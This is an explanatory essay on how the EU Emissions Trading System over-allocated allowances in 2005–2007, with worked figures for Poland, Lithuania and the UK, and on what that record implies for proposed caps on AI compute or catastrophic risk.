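# Over-allocation in the first phase of the EU carbon market and its warning for caps on catastrophic AI risk

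## How a cap with tradable permits works, and how it might be applied to AI risk

The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which opened in 2005, was the first international market in rights to emit greenhouse gases. In its first three years, governments issued more emission rights than the covered plants used, and by 2007 the rights were worth almost nothing. The system survived under tighter rules. A few writers now suggest governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, by capping the total computing power developers may use or the total risk they may create. Like the first European cap, any such cap would be based on estimates, which could be wrong.

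Under cap-and-trade, a government decides how many tonnes of a pollutant a group of firms may emit in a given period (the cap) and issues that number of allowances, each good for one tonne. It gives away or auctions the allowances, which firms may then trade. After each year, every firm reports its emissions, a verifier checks the report, and the firm surrenders one allowance for each tonne it emitted. A firm with too few allowances pays a penalty. The government limits total emissions but does not set a limit for each firm.

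### Two firms and a cap

An invented example shows how the price of an allowance arises. Without the scheme, a power company and a cement maker would each emit 100 tonnes a year, so their joint counterfactual emissions are 200 tonnes. The government caps their total at 160 tonnes and gives each firm 80 one-tonne allowances. The power company can cut emissions by burning gas instead of coal. Avoiding its first tonne costs about €1, its tenth €10 and its thirtieth €30. The cement maker's costs rise three times as fast, so avoiding its tenth tonne costs €30.

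Without trading, each firm would have to cut 20 tonnes, at a cost of €200 to the power company and €600 to the cement maker. The cement maker's twentieth tonne costs €60 to cut, while the power company's twenty-first would cost only €21. Both gain if the power company cuts one more tonne and sells the spare allowance to the cement maker for between €21 and €60. Both firms keep gaining from such trades until the next tonne costs the same at each, which happens when the power company has cut 30 tonnes and the cement maker 10. The price settles at €30. Trading reduces the total cost from €800 to €600, and emissions are 160 tonnes either way.

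How the government divides the allowances affects each firm's wealth but not how much it cuts. If the power company had received 100 allowances and the cement maker 60, they would still have cut 30 and 10 tonnes at a price of €30, but the power company would have sold 30 allowances instead of 10. In market terms, the power company is "long" (it holds more allowances than its emissions require) and the cement maker is "short". A firm being long doesn't prove that the cap is loose. Here the power company received as many allowances as it would have emitted without a cap, and the cap still forced 40 tonnes of cuts.

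Now let the government issue 210 allowances, 105 to each firm. Neither has to cut anything, each has five to spare, and there is nobody to sell them to. The price is zero, and even the €1 tonne is no longer worth avoiding. With the cost figures above, the price in euros follows a simple rule:

price = 0.75 × (counterfactual − cap), or zero if the cap is the larger number.

A cap is binding when it is low enough to force someone to reduce. A small error in setting it can do a lot of damage because the price depends on the gap between two large numbers, the cap and the counterfactual (what firms would have emitted without the cap), and the government knows only the cap. Suppose it believes the counterfactual to be 200 tonnes, wants a mild cut of 5 percent, issues 190 allowances and expects a price of €7.50. If the firms would actually have emitted only 188 tonnes, the cap is not binding and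 the price is zero. A 6 percent error in the baseline, the government's estimate of the counterfactual, has removed the whole incentive to reduce.

The same error can enter through individual firms' allocations. Under grandfathering, a firm's allocation is a fraction of its own past emissions. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write it as A = γH, where H is the firm's historical emissions and γ is a number below one. In the first version of the example, H is 100 and γ is 0.8. If H is 10 percent too high, so is A. The usual alternative, benchmarking, multiplies a firm's current output by a standard rate, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel.

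A surplus allowance can stay valuable if its holder is allowed to save it for a later period, a practice economists call banking. Firms that expect allowances to be scarce under the next cap will pay for a spare one today.

### The EU Emissions Trading System

The European scheme covered power stations, specified industrial sectors such as oil refining, and any combustion plant with a thermal input above 20 megawatts, even one that served a commercial or institutional building. *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* (Ellerman and Joskow, 2008) puts the number of facilities at about 12,000 and their share of EU carbon dioxide emissions at about half. The scheme did not cover transport or most heating of buildings.

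The first EU-wide cap was the sum of the totals set by member states, of which there were 25 at first. Under the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), the market's founding law, each state drew up a national allocation plan that set its total and listed the recipients. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could reject a plan that broke the criteria. The directive also required governments to give away at least 95 percent of allowances in 2005–2007 and at least 90 percent in 2008–2012.

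Governments issued each year's allowances by 28 February. An operator without a satisfactorily verified emissions report by 31 March could not sell allowances until it had one. By 30 April, every operator had to surrender enough allowances to cover its emissions from the previous calendar year. The penalty for missing allowances was €40 a tonne in the first phase and €100 afterwards. Under Article 16, in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, an operator that paid the penalty still had to surrender the missing allowances the following year.

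Plants received each year's allowances two months before they had to surrender allowances for the previous year's emissions, so a plant that ran short for 2005 could use its 2006 allocation. Plants could also save allowances from one year to the next within a phase, but they could not save 2007 allowances for 2008 or use 2008 allowances for 2007. Ellerman and Joskow consider this restriction one of the first phase's major design flaws, though they find the motive understandable. The EU had binding targets from 2008 under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and did not want failures in the trial years to interfere with meeting them.

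The European Commission describes the first phase as a pilot for "learning by doing". Its account of the three phases comes down to this:

| Phase | Coverage | Cap | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Carbon dioxide from power generation and energy-intensive industry | Sum of national caps, based on estimates | Almost all free |
| 2008–2012 | Adds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, some nitrous oxide, and aviation from 2012 | Sum of national caps, about 6.5% below 2005, based on verified emissions | About 90% free |
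| 2013–2020 | More sectors and gases | One EU-wide cap | Auctioning as the default, common rules for what remained free |

By the third phase the system covered more than 11,000 power stations and industrial plants in 31 countries, as well as flights between them, according to the European Commission (2017). In every phase, an allowance stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another gas, and an operator could establish afterwards how many tonnes it had emitted.

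### Proposals to ration AI by compute or by risk

Most market-based ideas for AI do not ration anything. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), for instance, proposes using insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. An insurer may charge a careless developer more, but nobody limits the total risk. Bornstein and Bedi do propose a cap-and-trade system for AI, but its allowances would not measure catastrophic risk. The system is meant to improve computing efficiency. It would reduce the computation that companies use to run their models, lower the resulting emissions and let small, efficient firms earn money.

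In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph makes the proposal closest to a carbon market for dangerous AI. A regulator would first use thresholds of computing power ("compute") and related signals of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It would then cap the compute available for such runs in a period and require developers to hold tradable permits denominated in compute units. A risk multiplier based on independent evaluations would lower the number of permits needed per unit of compute for developers with strong safeguards and low misuse risk, and raise it for careless ones. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme.

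Christoph argues for using compute because it can be counted. Cloud providers already log use by the hour, whereas a rule about what a model can do requires subjective judgement. The multiplier reduces this advantage because it depends on evaluators' ratings. Suppose the cap is 1,000 permits (the numbers are invented). If every developer has a multiplier of 1, the cap allows 1,000 units of compute. If evaluators later rate everyone at 0.8, the same permits cover 1,250 units. The cap has loosened by a quarter even though compute was measured correctly, and whether that is right depends entirely on whether the models became safer. A regulator could hold physical compute constant by adjusting the number of permits whenever the multipliers changed, but Christoph does not say whether it should.

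He acknowledges other limits. "Compute is not harm", he writes, and developers might split up their work to stay under the thresholds. He also cites the European precedent, including the over-allocation and the price crash, and concludes that imperfect pricing is still better than no pricing. This is persuasive when the price is merely too low, but less so when it is zero, because a firm then gains nothing by avoiding another tonne of emissions or adding another safeguard. Europe's failed first phase did, however, leave behind a working system for measuring emissions.

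Another approach omits trading and measures risk directly. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask each developer to first set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, preferably stated as a probability times a severity per year. They then treat this tolerance as a budget. Improving a model's coding ability, for example, introduces scenarios of AI-enabled cyberattack, so a developer that wanted to do this would use more of its budget on coding and have less left for other capabilities.

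Campos and colleagues make the budget usable by translating it into pairs of thresholds. Each pair matches a measurable sign of danger with a required level of protection. In their fictional example, a model that solves 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks must have a specified grade of security around it, to keep the chance of a given amount of economic damage below 1 percent a year. If the developer cannot reach the required protection, development stops until it can. They believe regulators should set the tolerance, as the US aviation authority does for catastrophic aircraft failures (less than one per billion flight hours). They note that, at the time of writing, no AI developer had explicitly set one of its own.

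A cap on the sum of all developers' risks would limit the total, which a separate budget for each developer does not do. If ten developers each keep to a 1 percent yearly chance of causing some disaster, and their risks are independent, the combined chance is about 9.6 percent a year, and an eleventh developer would raise it further.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, work on a smaller scale still, that of a single AI system after its release. They define risk as expected harm, each possible outcome's damage weighted by its probability, and divide it approximately among the system's datasets, hardware and models:

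R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model).

Each part has its own risk budget. Monitoring software tracks the system's inputs and behavior, compares them with what it predicted, and updates a probability distribution over the three hidden risk levels. When an estimate exceeds its budget, the software restricts that part, for example by limiting which data or how much hardware the system may use. The three budgets apply separately, so even within one system, unused room under the hardware limit cannot be traded to offset an excess under the model limit.

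CENTRY would add continual revision to a permit scheme. A carbon regulator in 2005 fixed its totals for three years using one round of estimates, whereas Banerjee and Raju would update their estimates with every interaction. But they state that the true risk generally can't be observed directly, and their guarantees about it hold only if the estimates are well calibrated, among other assumptions. Expected harm also differs from the probability of catastrophe. A 1 percent chance of 100 deaths and a 0.001 percent chance of 100,000 deaths both have an expected toll of one death, but only the second is a small chance of an enormous loss.

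### A yearly cap on catastrophe probability

Christoph's tradable permits are measured in compute. Campos and colleagues use budgets measured in risk, which developers cannot trade with each other. A cap on catastrophe probability could combine the two ideas by letting developers trade permits measured in risk. This scheme is hypothetical, as no jurisdiction is known to have one and neither Christoph nor Campos and colleagues propose it in this form.

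It would work as follows. An authority defines what counts as a catastrophe, say an AI-caused event that kills more than a stated number of people, and decides how much probability of such an event it will tolerate in a year from all covered models together. Let that be 1 in 1,000. It divides this total into 1,000 risk permits, each of which is the right to add one millionth to the estimated probability. An official assessor gives every model a risk rating, r, the estimated probability that this model causes a catastrophe during the year. The developer surrenders permits equal to the rating, so that across n models

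r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ 0.001.

Adding probabilities this way is a fair approximation while they are small. For ten models with independent risks, each rated at 100 millionths, the sum is 0.1 percent, and the exact chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 0.09996 percent. If the risks are not independent, that chance is still no higher than the sum, provided each rating is correct and accounts for the other models in use.

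The market would then behave like the one for carbon. Suppose two developers have models rated at 700 and 500 millionths. They need 1,200 permits and only 1,000 exist, so they must cut their combined rating by 200 millionths by adding safeguards, restricting access or holding a model back. The developer that can do this more cheaply does more of it and sells permits to the other. If the assessor had instead rated the same two models at 450 and 400, they would need only 850 permits, 150 would be left over, and the price would be zero. Neither developer would then earn anything by making its model safer.

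Europe's over-allocation came to light within about sixteen months, when the first verified emissions were published in April 2006 and the allowance price dropped sharply. A risk rating can't be checked against a later measurement in this way. The developer would surrender permits against the estimate itself, and a year without a catastrophe would be expected whether the true probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The European record bears on what happens to such a cap when the numbers behind it are wrong, and on whether anyone could tell.

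## Baselines: how the allowance totals for 2005 to 2007 were set

The EU adopted its emissions trading directive in October 2003, and the first national allocation plans were due by March 2004. In those five months, governments had to find out how much carbon dioxide each covered plant had emitted, which almost none of them knew. *The Allocation of European Union Allowances* (Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman, 2006) compares how ten member states, which together held more than 70 percent of the allowances, did this.

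A typical government asked firms for their plants' past emissions and averaged several years into a baseline. It then forecast emissions for 2005–2007 and chose a national total of allowances. It divided this total among sectors and plants, reserved some allowances for plants not yet built, and sent the plan to the European Commission. The total could come out too high because data were missing, firms stood to gain from high figures, growth forecasts were optimistic, or governments wanted to be generous to their own industries. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

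### Collecting emissions plant by plant

Every country already had a reasonably good national inventory of carbon dioxide emissions, but statisticians had compiled it from total fuel use, so it didn't show how much an individual paper mill emitted. Governments needed figures at that level because the directive required them to allocate allowances to individual installations. Some ministries had records for individual plants, but these differed by as much as 20 percent from what firms submitted for the allocation. Germany and Sweden had long experience of regulation, yet their problem was as large as Spain's and Italy's. Among the ten countries, only Denmark avoided the problem, because it had already run its own carbon dioxide trading scheme.

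The low size threshold added to the work. In the United Kingdom, 80 percent of the sites produced just 6 percent of the emissions, but officials needed figures from all of them. Even if all these small sites had overstated their emissions by 20 percent, the British baseline would have been only about 1 percent too high.

Governments also lacked the legal power to demand the data, so they relied on what industry sent in voluntarily while they sought that power. The plans were still late. According to the European Commission (2004), sixteen states had submitted a plan by 25 June 2004, and only eight of the plans were complete enough for a decision. The Commission approved the last plan, from Greece, in June 2005, almost six months after the market opened.

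Missing data also limited which years governments could use. Germany wanted to base allocations on 1990, the usual reference year for Kyoto targets, because that would have rewarded firms that had cut their emissions early. But by 2003 nobody could reconstruct what individual plants had emitted in 1990. The United Kingdom, Sweden and Denmark could go back to 1998, and most other countries used only the most recent few years. Germany and Spain averaged emissions over three years, and the United Kingdom averaged them over six.

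Several countries then let plants adjust the average. British firms could drop an unrepresentative low year. In Spain, Denmark and the Czech Republic, a plant whose most recent emissions were above its average could use those emissions instead. Hungary negotiated a baseline with each large emitter.

Such rules are easy to defend for a single plant, since a year with a long breakdown is a poor guide to normal operation. But they could only raise the baselines, whereas poor data alone could as easily have made the totals too low as too high. For example, a plant that emitted 100, 100, 70, 100, 110 and 120 tonnes over six years would average 100 tonnes, or 106 without its lowest year. In any year some plants have breakdowns, so if every plant drops its lowest year, the baselines add up to more than the plants' combined emissions in an average year.

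### Firms' interest in a high figure

*The EU Emissions Trading System*, a review by Brown, Hanafi and Petsonk (2012) for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, traces the first-period surplus to this stage. Governments allocated free allowances based on firms' own estimates of their emissions, so a firm that reported more could expect more allowances. Firms had to provide detailed data on their actual emissions only once the scheme was running.

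There is good evidence that firms had a motive to overstate their emissions, but it doesn't establish that they lied. Buchner and colleagues report that the affected firms appear to have cooperated fully and in good faith. They point out that a plant that sent no data would have received no allowances, so firms had a reason to respond. But wanting allowances would also lead a firm to report high emissions. Without verified figures for the baseline years, it is hard to say how much firms exaggerated.

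Ministries cross-checked the submissions and tested each proposed distribution against the data, usually in long negotiations with sector associations. Ireland's government involved industry less closely. It gave the technical work to the independent agency that issued environmental permits, because of an investigation into an earlier scandal over similar grants. Elsewhere, rival firms provided some of the scrutiny. Once a total was fixed, more allowances for one firm meant fewer for others, and Buchner and colleagues found that firms worried as much about what competitors would get as about getting more themselves.

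Rivalry between plants does more to keep their shares accurate than to keep the total accurate. Suppose ten identical plants each emitted 100 tonnes, and the government has fixed their joint allocation at 1,000 allowances, divided in proportion to reported emissions. If one plant reports 110 tonnes, it receives about 109 allowances and the other nine get about 99 each, so they have a reason to object. If the government instead sets the total by adding up the reports, all ten can report 110 tonnes and receive 1,100 allowances between them. No plant loses by this, so none has a reason to object.

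### Forecasting emissions for 2005–2007

Governments mostly used economic models to forecast emissions and set the total near the forecast, rather than simply adding up claims. Most of the new member states capped their totals at expected emissions, and most of the fifteen older members went slightly below. Kyoto targets had little influence on the totals. Denmark's target was about 26 percent below its recent emissions and Poland's about 40 percent above, yet both countries issued somewhat more allowances than their covered plants had recently emitted. Countries whose emissions were far above their targets planned to make up the difference by buying emission credits abroad.

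Forecasts gave officials a way to challenge industry's claims. István Bart, who covered Hungary for the same project, wrote that a reasonable forecast for a sector is by definition lower than the sum of the amounts each firm in it would need to feel safe. But no existing model covered exactly the plants in the scheme. Firms also argued that their own products would grow faster than the rest of their industry, and the United Kingdom, which had proposed 14 sectors, ended up with 52.

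The more basic problem was that governments wanted such small cuts. Grubb and Neuhoff, in *Allocation and competitiveness in the EU emissions trading scheme*, put the first-period cutback at about 1 percent of projected needs. A forecast error of a few percent was therefore enough to turn the planned shortage into a surplus. The same error would have made little difference in the American sulfur dioxide program, which required cuts of more than half of historical emissions.

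Grubb and Neuhoff conclude from both evidence and theory that allocations based on projections tend to be too high. They add that the surplus in the first-year figures understates the problem, because gas became unexpectedly expensive in 2005 and power companies burned more coal instead, which raised their emissions above what forecasters had assumed. According to the environmental news site edie, the Commission thought at the time that France had exaggerated its emissions growth and asked for a further cut of 4.5 million tonnes.

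### Dividing the total and reserving a part

When a government expected a shortage of allowances, it usually gave industrial plants as many as they were likely to need and left power stations short. Power companies faced no competition from outside the EU, and officials believed these companies could cut emissions more cheaply than others by switching from coal to gas.

Germany instead gave plants allowances for their full baseline of process emissions, the carbon dioxide released by chemical reactions such as those that turn limestone into cement. For emissions from burning fuel, it multiplied the baseline by a compliance factor. With a hypothetical factor of 0.97, a cement plant with a baseline of 60 tonnes from limestone and 40 from fuel would receive 60 + 0.97 × 40 = 98.8 allowances.

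Allocating by benchmark would have removed the advantage of having emitted a lot in the past. Many countries tried it, but few kept it, because plants in the same industry make different products. The Netherlands developed 120 benchmarks before giving up. Germany's electricity companies alone asked for 26. Benchmarks also require data on output, which firms were less willing to reveal than data on emissions.

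All 25 states set aside free allowances for new plants, which American trading schemes rarely do. No government wanted to lose an investment to a neighbor that offered free allowances. Among the ten countries, the reserves ranged from 0.5 percent of the national total in Germany and Poland to 6.5 percent in Italy and the United Kingdom. Each reserve came out of the national total, but it could still add to a surplus if the expected plants were never built. Germany and Spain would cancel any unclaimed allowances. Most others intended to sell them, generally in 2007, the last year anyone could use them.

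### Generous governments and the Commission's cuts

When a government issued too many allowances, its firms could sell the surplus abroad, while the resulting fall in price affected every holder in Europe. Grubb described the arrangement as "almost as if each country was allowed to print its own Euros". The remark appears in *Emissions Trading Scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2006), from the European Wind Energy Association, whose members would have gained from a high carbon price.

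There is some direct evidence that governments acted on this incentive. Britain asked for more allowances after its total of 736 million had been approved. The Commission refused in April 2005, as Agence Europe reported, but the EU's Court of First Instance later ruled, in *United Kingdom v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), that it had been wrong to reject the request as inadmissible. Still, the British total was about 10 percent below recent emissions, the tightest of the ten by that measure. Buchner and colleagues also argue against the idea that industry simply got what it wanted through lobbying. They describe governments as trying to settle conflicting claims fairly. For instance, governments set aside reserves for new competitors, which established firms had no reason to want.

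The Commission used its power to reject plans mainly to enforce two conditions. The total had to be no larger than plants were likely to need, and governments could not adjust allocations after seeing what plants emitted. It struck such later adjustments out of 13 plans. Taking back allowances from a plant that emits less than expected removes part of its reward for cutting emissions. But the ban on adjustments also meant that a total based on a bad estimate would stay in force for three years. If the data improved, a government could move allowances between plants but could not correct the total.

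The Commission demanded cuts in 14 of the 25 plans, totalling over 290 million allowances, or about 4 percent of what governments had proposed. This left about 6.57 billion for some 11,400 installations. The figures come from Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading European Commission approves last allocation plan* (2005), which reproduces the Commission's press release. Poland alone accounted for 141.3 million, almost half of the reduction. The Czech site Enviweb carried a report that the allowance price rose 8 percent after the decision on Poland, briefly reaching €10.30. At €10 each, the allowances Poland lost would have been worth about €1.4 billion.

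The Commission's cuts of 290 million allowances came to about 97 million a year. Ellerman and Buchner (2006) calculated in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* that, even after the cuts, plants received about 81 million more allowances for 2005 than they needed to cover that year's emissions. Without the cuts, the surplus would probably have been about twice as large. However, the Commission was judging forecasts and had no verified emissions to check them against.

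### Poland and Lithuania in numbers

Poland's *National Allocation Plan for CO2 Emission Allowances* (2004) based its total on the country's Kyoto Protocol target, 6 percent below 1988 emissions, rather than on what the plants were emitting. The collapse of communist-era industry had already brought national emissions well below that target, to 317.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2001. The Ministry of the Environment drew a path that would rise to the Kyoto limit by 2008–2012, took the average for 2005–2007 from it, and multiplied this by 68 percent, the covered plants' share of national emissions.

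| Poland | Million tonnes of CO₂ a year |
|---|---|
| National emissions in 1988 | 476.6 |
| Kyoto limit for 2008–2012 | 448 |
| Point chosen on the path for 2005–2007 | 420.9 |
| Proposed allowances (68% of 420.9) | 286.2 |
| The ministry's forecast of national emissions in 2005 | 363.4 |
| Covered plants' share of that forecast (68%, calculated) | 247.1 |
| Allowances after the Commission's cut | 239.1 |
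| Covered plants' emissions in 2005 | 205.4 |

The proposal exceeded the plants' 2005 emissions by about 81 million tonnes a year. About 39 million of the excess arose because the government allocated by the Kyoto path, although its own forecast was lower. The other 42 million is the gap between the forecast and 2005 emissions, which reflects optimistic growth assumptions, data errors and any emissions that plants avoided because of the scheme. The Commission's cut of 47.1 million a year removed the first part and a little of the second. This split is approximate because it assumes that the 68 percent share still held in 2005, and because Ellerman and Buchner extrapolated the 2005 emissions from plants with about 90 percent of the Polish allocation.

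The ministry openly argued that Poland was about 30 percent below its Kyoto limit and could therefore give every plant enough allowances to cover its needs without breaking any commitment. It called the resulting figures "caps" and promised that the government would make every effort to keep emissions below them. The government expected nobody to reach these caps, so they would not constrain emissions. The directive asked for totals consistent with a path towards the Kyoto target, which supported Poland's method, but it also forbade issuing more allowances than plants were likely to need. The Commission enforced the second requirement, and edie's *Commission conditionally accepts Polish NAP* reports that it found the plan exceeded projected emissions.

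The growth assumptions were also generous. The ministry expected emissions in every sector to be higher in 2005–2007 than in 2001, by 8.7 percent for heating plants, 37.8 percent for cement and 39.3 percent for sugar. It was right that 2001 was an unusually bad year, when Polish factories produced only 1.5 million tonnes of sugar, against about 2 million in both 2000 and 2002. But on top of the assumed growth, the ministry gave sugar plants a "safety margin" of 13.6 percent so that they would not have to buy allowances after bad weather. In a normal year, the plants would not need these extra allowances and could sell them.

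Polish officials did not think they had been generous. The head of the national emissions center called the Commission's decision to reduce Poland's total "nonsense", according to an American diplomatic cable that the news site Scoop published. In 2005, the plants emitted about 14 percent less than even the reduced total.

Lithuania used a different method and did worse. The International Energy Agency (IEA) paper *Summary of Recent Developments on Emission Trading in Lithuania* gives a total of 36.8 million allowances for the three years, or about 12.3 million a year. The government kept 5 percent for new plants, set aside 1.5 percent for auction and gave away the rest. It had proposed 3.9 million more but withdrew them before the Commission approved the plan. The Kyoto target did not constrain the total here either, because Lithuania had promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 8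 percent from 1990 and they had already fallen by about 60 percent. In 2005, Lithuanian plants received 13.5 million allowances and emitted 6.6 million tonnes, by Ellerman and Buchner's count.

Lithuania set allowances for power and heating plants using benchmarks tied to the energy they planned to supply. A plant could not gain from high past emissions, but its allocation depended on a forecast of its output, which was unusually hard to make. Lithuania shut the first reactor of its Ignalina nuclear plant on 31 December 2004, the day before the carbon market opened, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2006). Officials may have expected fossil-fuel plants to replace much of the lost electricity. *EC emissions reductions irk Lithuania*, in The Baltic Times, reported that an environment ministry official cited the closure and expected economic growth when he objected to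 a lower limit for the next period. It is less clear how much the closure contributed to the first total.

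## Over-allocation: what it means and how much of it there was

Lithuanian plants received about twice as many allowances for 2005 as they used. Some of the difference may have come from plants cutting their emissions, as the scheme intended, rather than from over-allocation. The official registry recorded how many allowances plants received and how much they emitted. To separate over-allocation from real cuts, economists also needed to know how much the plants would have emitted without the scheme, which they could only estimate.

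### Two meanings of "too many"

Ellerman and Buchner describe two standards of over-allocation. Under the strict one, governments over-allocate when they issue allowances for more than firms would have emitted without the scheme. The looser one also covers a cap that forces some cuts, but fewer than it should. If the aim is a 5 percent cut and the cap requires only 2 percent, a critic could call the remaining 3 percent over-allocation.

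They would keep the word "over-allocation" for the strict case because everyone can agree that such a cap is too high. The looser meaning depends on how ambitious the speaker thinks climate policy should be. The strict case also matters more for the price, which in that case falls to zero unless firms misjudge the situation or can bank their surplus.

Clò (2010), in *Economic Analysis of the European Climate Policy*, uses a version of the looser standard, under which a cap is too generous if it requires the covered sectors to make a smaller share of Europe's Kyoto cuts than their share of its emissions. For example, if those sectors produce half of the emissions and Europe must cut 100 million tonnes, the cap must require them to cut at least 50 million. By this measure, he finds over-allocation in both the first and the second trading period.

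Ellerman and Buchner found that over-allocation and abatement had both occurred. Clò incorrectly writes that they concluded governments had not over-allocated, and he presents his analysis as a disagreement with theirs. The two analyses are compatible, because a cap can be below the counterfactual and still require less than a proportional share of the emission cuts. A proportional share is also a debatable benchmark. If power stations can cut emissions more cheaply than car drivers can, a government that wants to keep costs down should ask more of the power stations.

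Even under the strict standard, a surplus alone doesn't prove over-allocation. A plant may have a surplus because it cut its emissions cheaply, like the power company in the two-firm example, and a paper mill may have one because it sold less than expected. Ellerman and Buchner argue that anyone who calls the mill over-allocated must also call a plant with unexpectedly high sales under-allocated.

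A mild winter is harder to classify when it affects the whole market. It lowers the emissions that would have occurred without a cap, so a cap that would have forced cuts in an average year may force none. By the strict definition this is over-allocation even if officials made the best possible forecast, because the definition depends only on the outcome.

### The surplus in the 2005 figures

The Commission published emissions for individual installations in May 2006. Updated to the end of October, the data covered 10,046 installations in 23 countries, every member state except Cyprus and Malta. These installations received 2,087.9 million allowances for 2005 and emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes. The surplus was 81.3 million allowances, or 3.9 percent of the allocation.

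This figure leaves out most of the allowances that governments had reserved for new plants, auctions and other purposes. Counting a third of each country's three-year total, instead of what plants received in 2005, adds about 85 million allowances and raises the surplus to about 8 percent. The larger figure is a better guide to the whole period because governments released most of the reserves before the end of 2007.

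The timing of allocations also distorts some national figures. Denmark appears to have had a 29 percent surplus in 2005, but it gave out 40 percent of its three-year allocation in that first year. If it had given out a third each year, its plants would have received about 31.1 million allowances for 2005 instead of 37.3 million, and the surplus would have been about 15 percent.

The surplus was in industry, where steel, paper and ceramics plants each held over 15 percent more allowances than they needed. Power and heating plants as a group were slightly short. Power plants in the fifteen older member states were short by about 63 million allowances, while those in the eight eastern ones had about 35 million to spare. Governments had intended part of this pattern when they divided up their allowances.

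A plant that was short of allowances did not have to cut its emissions either. According to an Italian registry analysis reported by Ellerman and Buchner, Italian plants covered 66 percent of their shortage with allowances from other plants in Italy, 16 percent with purchases from abroad, and the remaining 18 percent by using their own 2006 allowances early.

### The net ratio

Ellerman and Buchner look for over-allocation by comparing a country's overall position with the positions of its individual plants. The surpluses of all its long plants add up to its gross long position, and the shortages of all its short plants add up to its gross short position. The difference between the two is the country's net position. They then calculate

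net ratio = net position ÷ gross position on the same side,

where a country that is short overall gets a negative number. The ratio runs from −1, when no plant has a surplus, to +1, when no plant has a shortage. The United Kingdom and Lithuania are near opposite ends.

| 2005, million allowances or tonnes | United Kingdom | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances received by plants | 206.0 | 13.5 |
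| Emissions | 242.5 | 6.6 |
| Gross long position | 14.5 | 6.907 |
| Gross short position | 50.9 | 0.007 |
| Net position | −36.4 | +6.9 |
| Net ratio | −36.4 ÷ 50.9 = −0.72 | 6.9 ÷ 6.907 = +1.00 |

Only three of Lithuania's 100 installations were short of allowances. If the government had set a sensible total and divided it imperfectly, many more should have been short. In Britain, 344 plants had a surplus, but the combined shortfall of the others was far larger. Ellerman and Buchner write that it would be hard to argue that Britain had over-allocated, and equally hard to argue that Lithuania had not.

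Most countries lie between these cases, and the ratio is a less reliable guide to them. Suppose every plant in a country receives allowances equal to its counterfactual emissions, then cuts emissions by 5 percent in order to sell allowances abroad. Every plant is long and the ratio is +1, but there is no over-allocation. Or suppose two plants would each emit 100 tonnes and neither cuts its emissions. If the government gives one of them 130 allowances and the other 80, it has issued 10 too many, yet the ratio is only 10 ÷ 30, or +0.33. Ellerman and Buchner accept that a high ratio creates only a presumption of over-allocation, which other evidence can overturn.

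They put the dividing line at +0.6 but admit that theory does not require that value. Eleven countries, with 71 percent of all allowances, were below the line. The other twelve received 29 percent and needed about 24 percent to cover their emissions. From this surplus of about 5 percent, they estimate that over-allocation in 2005 may have been as much as 100 million allowances. A line at +0.4 would also class Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden as over-allocated, adding about 30 million.

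The estimate is larger than the EU's total surplus of 81 million allowances because it leaves out the countries that were short. But those countries affected the price as much as the others did, because a British power company could buy a spare Polish allowance. The cap could therefore bind for Europe as a whole even if Poland had too many allowances. The estimate also assumes that none of the surplus in the twelve countries came from abatement or from unusual conditions in 2005.

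### How much plants cut in 2005

To estimate abatement, Ellerman and Buchner started from the baseline emissions that governments had collected for their allocation plans. These came to 2,078 million tonnes for the 23 countries. They treated this total as emissions in 2002, roughly the middle of the baseline years, and then asked how much emissions would have changed by 2005 without a carbon price.

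Electricity production was about 5.5 percent higher in 2005 than in 2002, and industrial production about 4 percent higher. Emissions usually grow more slowly than output, because economies gradually emit less carbon dioxide for each euro of goods and services they produce. Allowing for this, they judged that covered emissions would have risen by between 1 and 2 percent a year without the carbon market. Emissions in 2005 would then have been between 2,140 and 2,210 million tonnes, which implies abatement of between about 130 and 200 million tonnes.

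The abatement estimate depends heavily on how fast this carbon intensity would have fallen without the scheme. In the 23 countries, it fell by 2.7 percent a year in the late 1990s but by only 0.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2004. If the faster decline had returned after 2002, the economic growth of those years would have implied counterfactual emissions of about 2,025 million tonnes and abatement of only about 19 million. Ellerman and Buchner had good reason to use the slower rate, since the countries' total emissions rose by 2.6 percent between 2002 and 2004. But nobody could measure what carbon intensity would have been in 2005 without the scheme.

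The baseline was a bigger worry. When they repeated the calculation for each country, abatement came to 144 million tonnes, with emissions 5.4 percent below the counterfactual in the older member states and 12.1 percent below it in the eastern ones. They doubted that eastern firms had cut so much more, because several eastern countries had been late to get their plans approved and open their registries, which made it hard for firms there to sell allowances. It is more likely that the eastern baselines were too high, which made ordinary emissions in 2005 look like a reduction.

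Ellerman and Buchner therefore calculated that abatement would have been zero if the baselines were 5 percent too high in the older member states and 12 percent too high in the eastern ones. They thought errors this large were unlikely across whole regions, though individual plants' figures could easily be that far off. They concluded that plants had probably cut emissions by between 50 and 200 million tonnes in 2005. They considered about half of the calculated 144 million tonnes a reasonable guess but called the choice arbitrary.

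The surplus, over-allocation and abatement are connected by simple arithmetic:

allowances − emissions = (allowances − counterfactual) + (counterfactual − emissions).

The left side is the surplus. On the right, the first bracket is over-allocation in the strict sense, and the second is abatement. Since the surplus is known, each estimate of abatement implies an amount of over-allocation for the EU as a whole. The table shows these amounts, calculated from Ellerman and Buchner's figures. A negative number means the cap was below the counterfactual and forced some cuts.

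| Abatement in 2005 (million tonnes) | Over-allocation, allowances given to plants (millions) | Over-allocation, including a year's share of reserves (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 166 |
| 50 | 31 | 116 |
| 70 | 11 | 96 |
| 144 | −62 | 23 |
| 200 | −119 | −34 |

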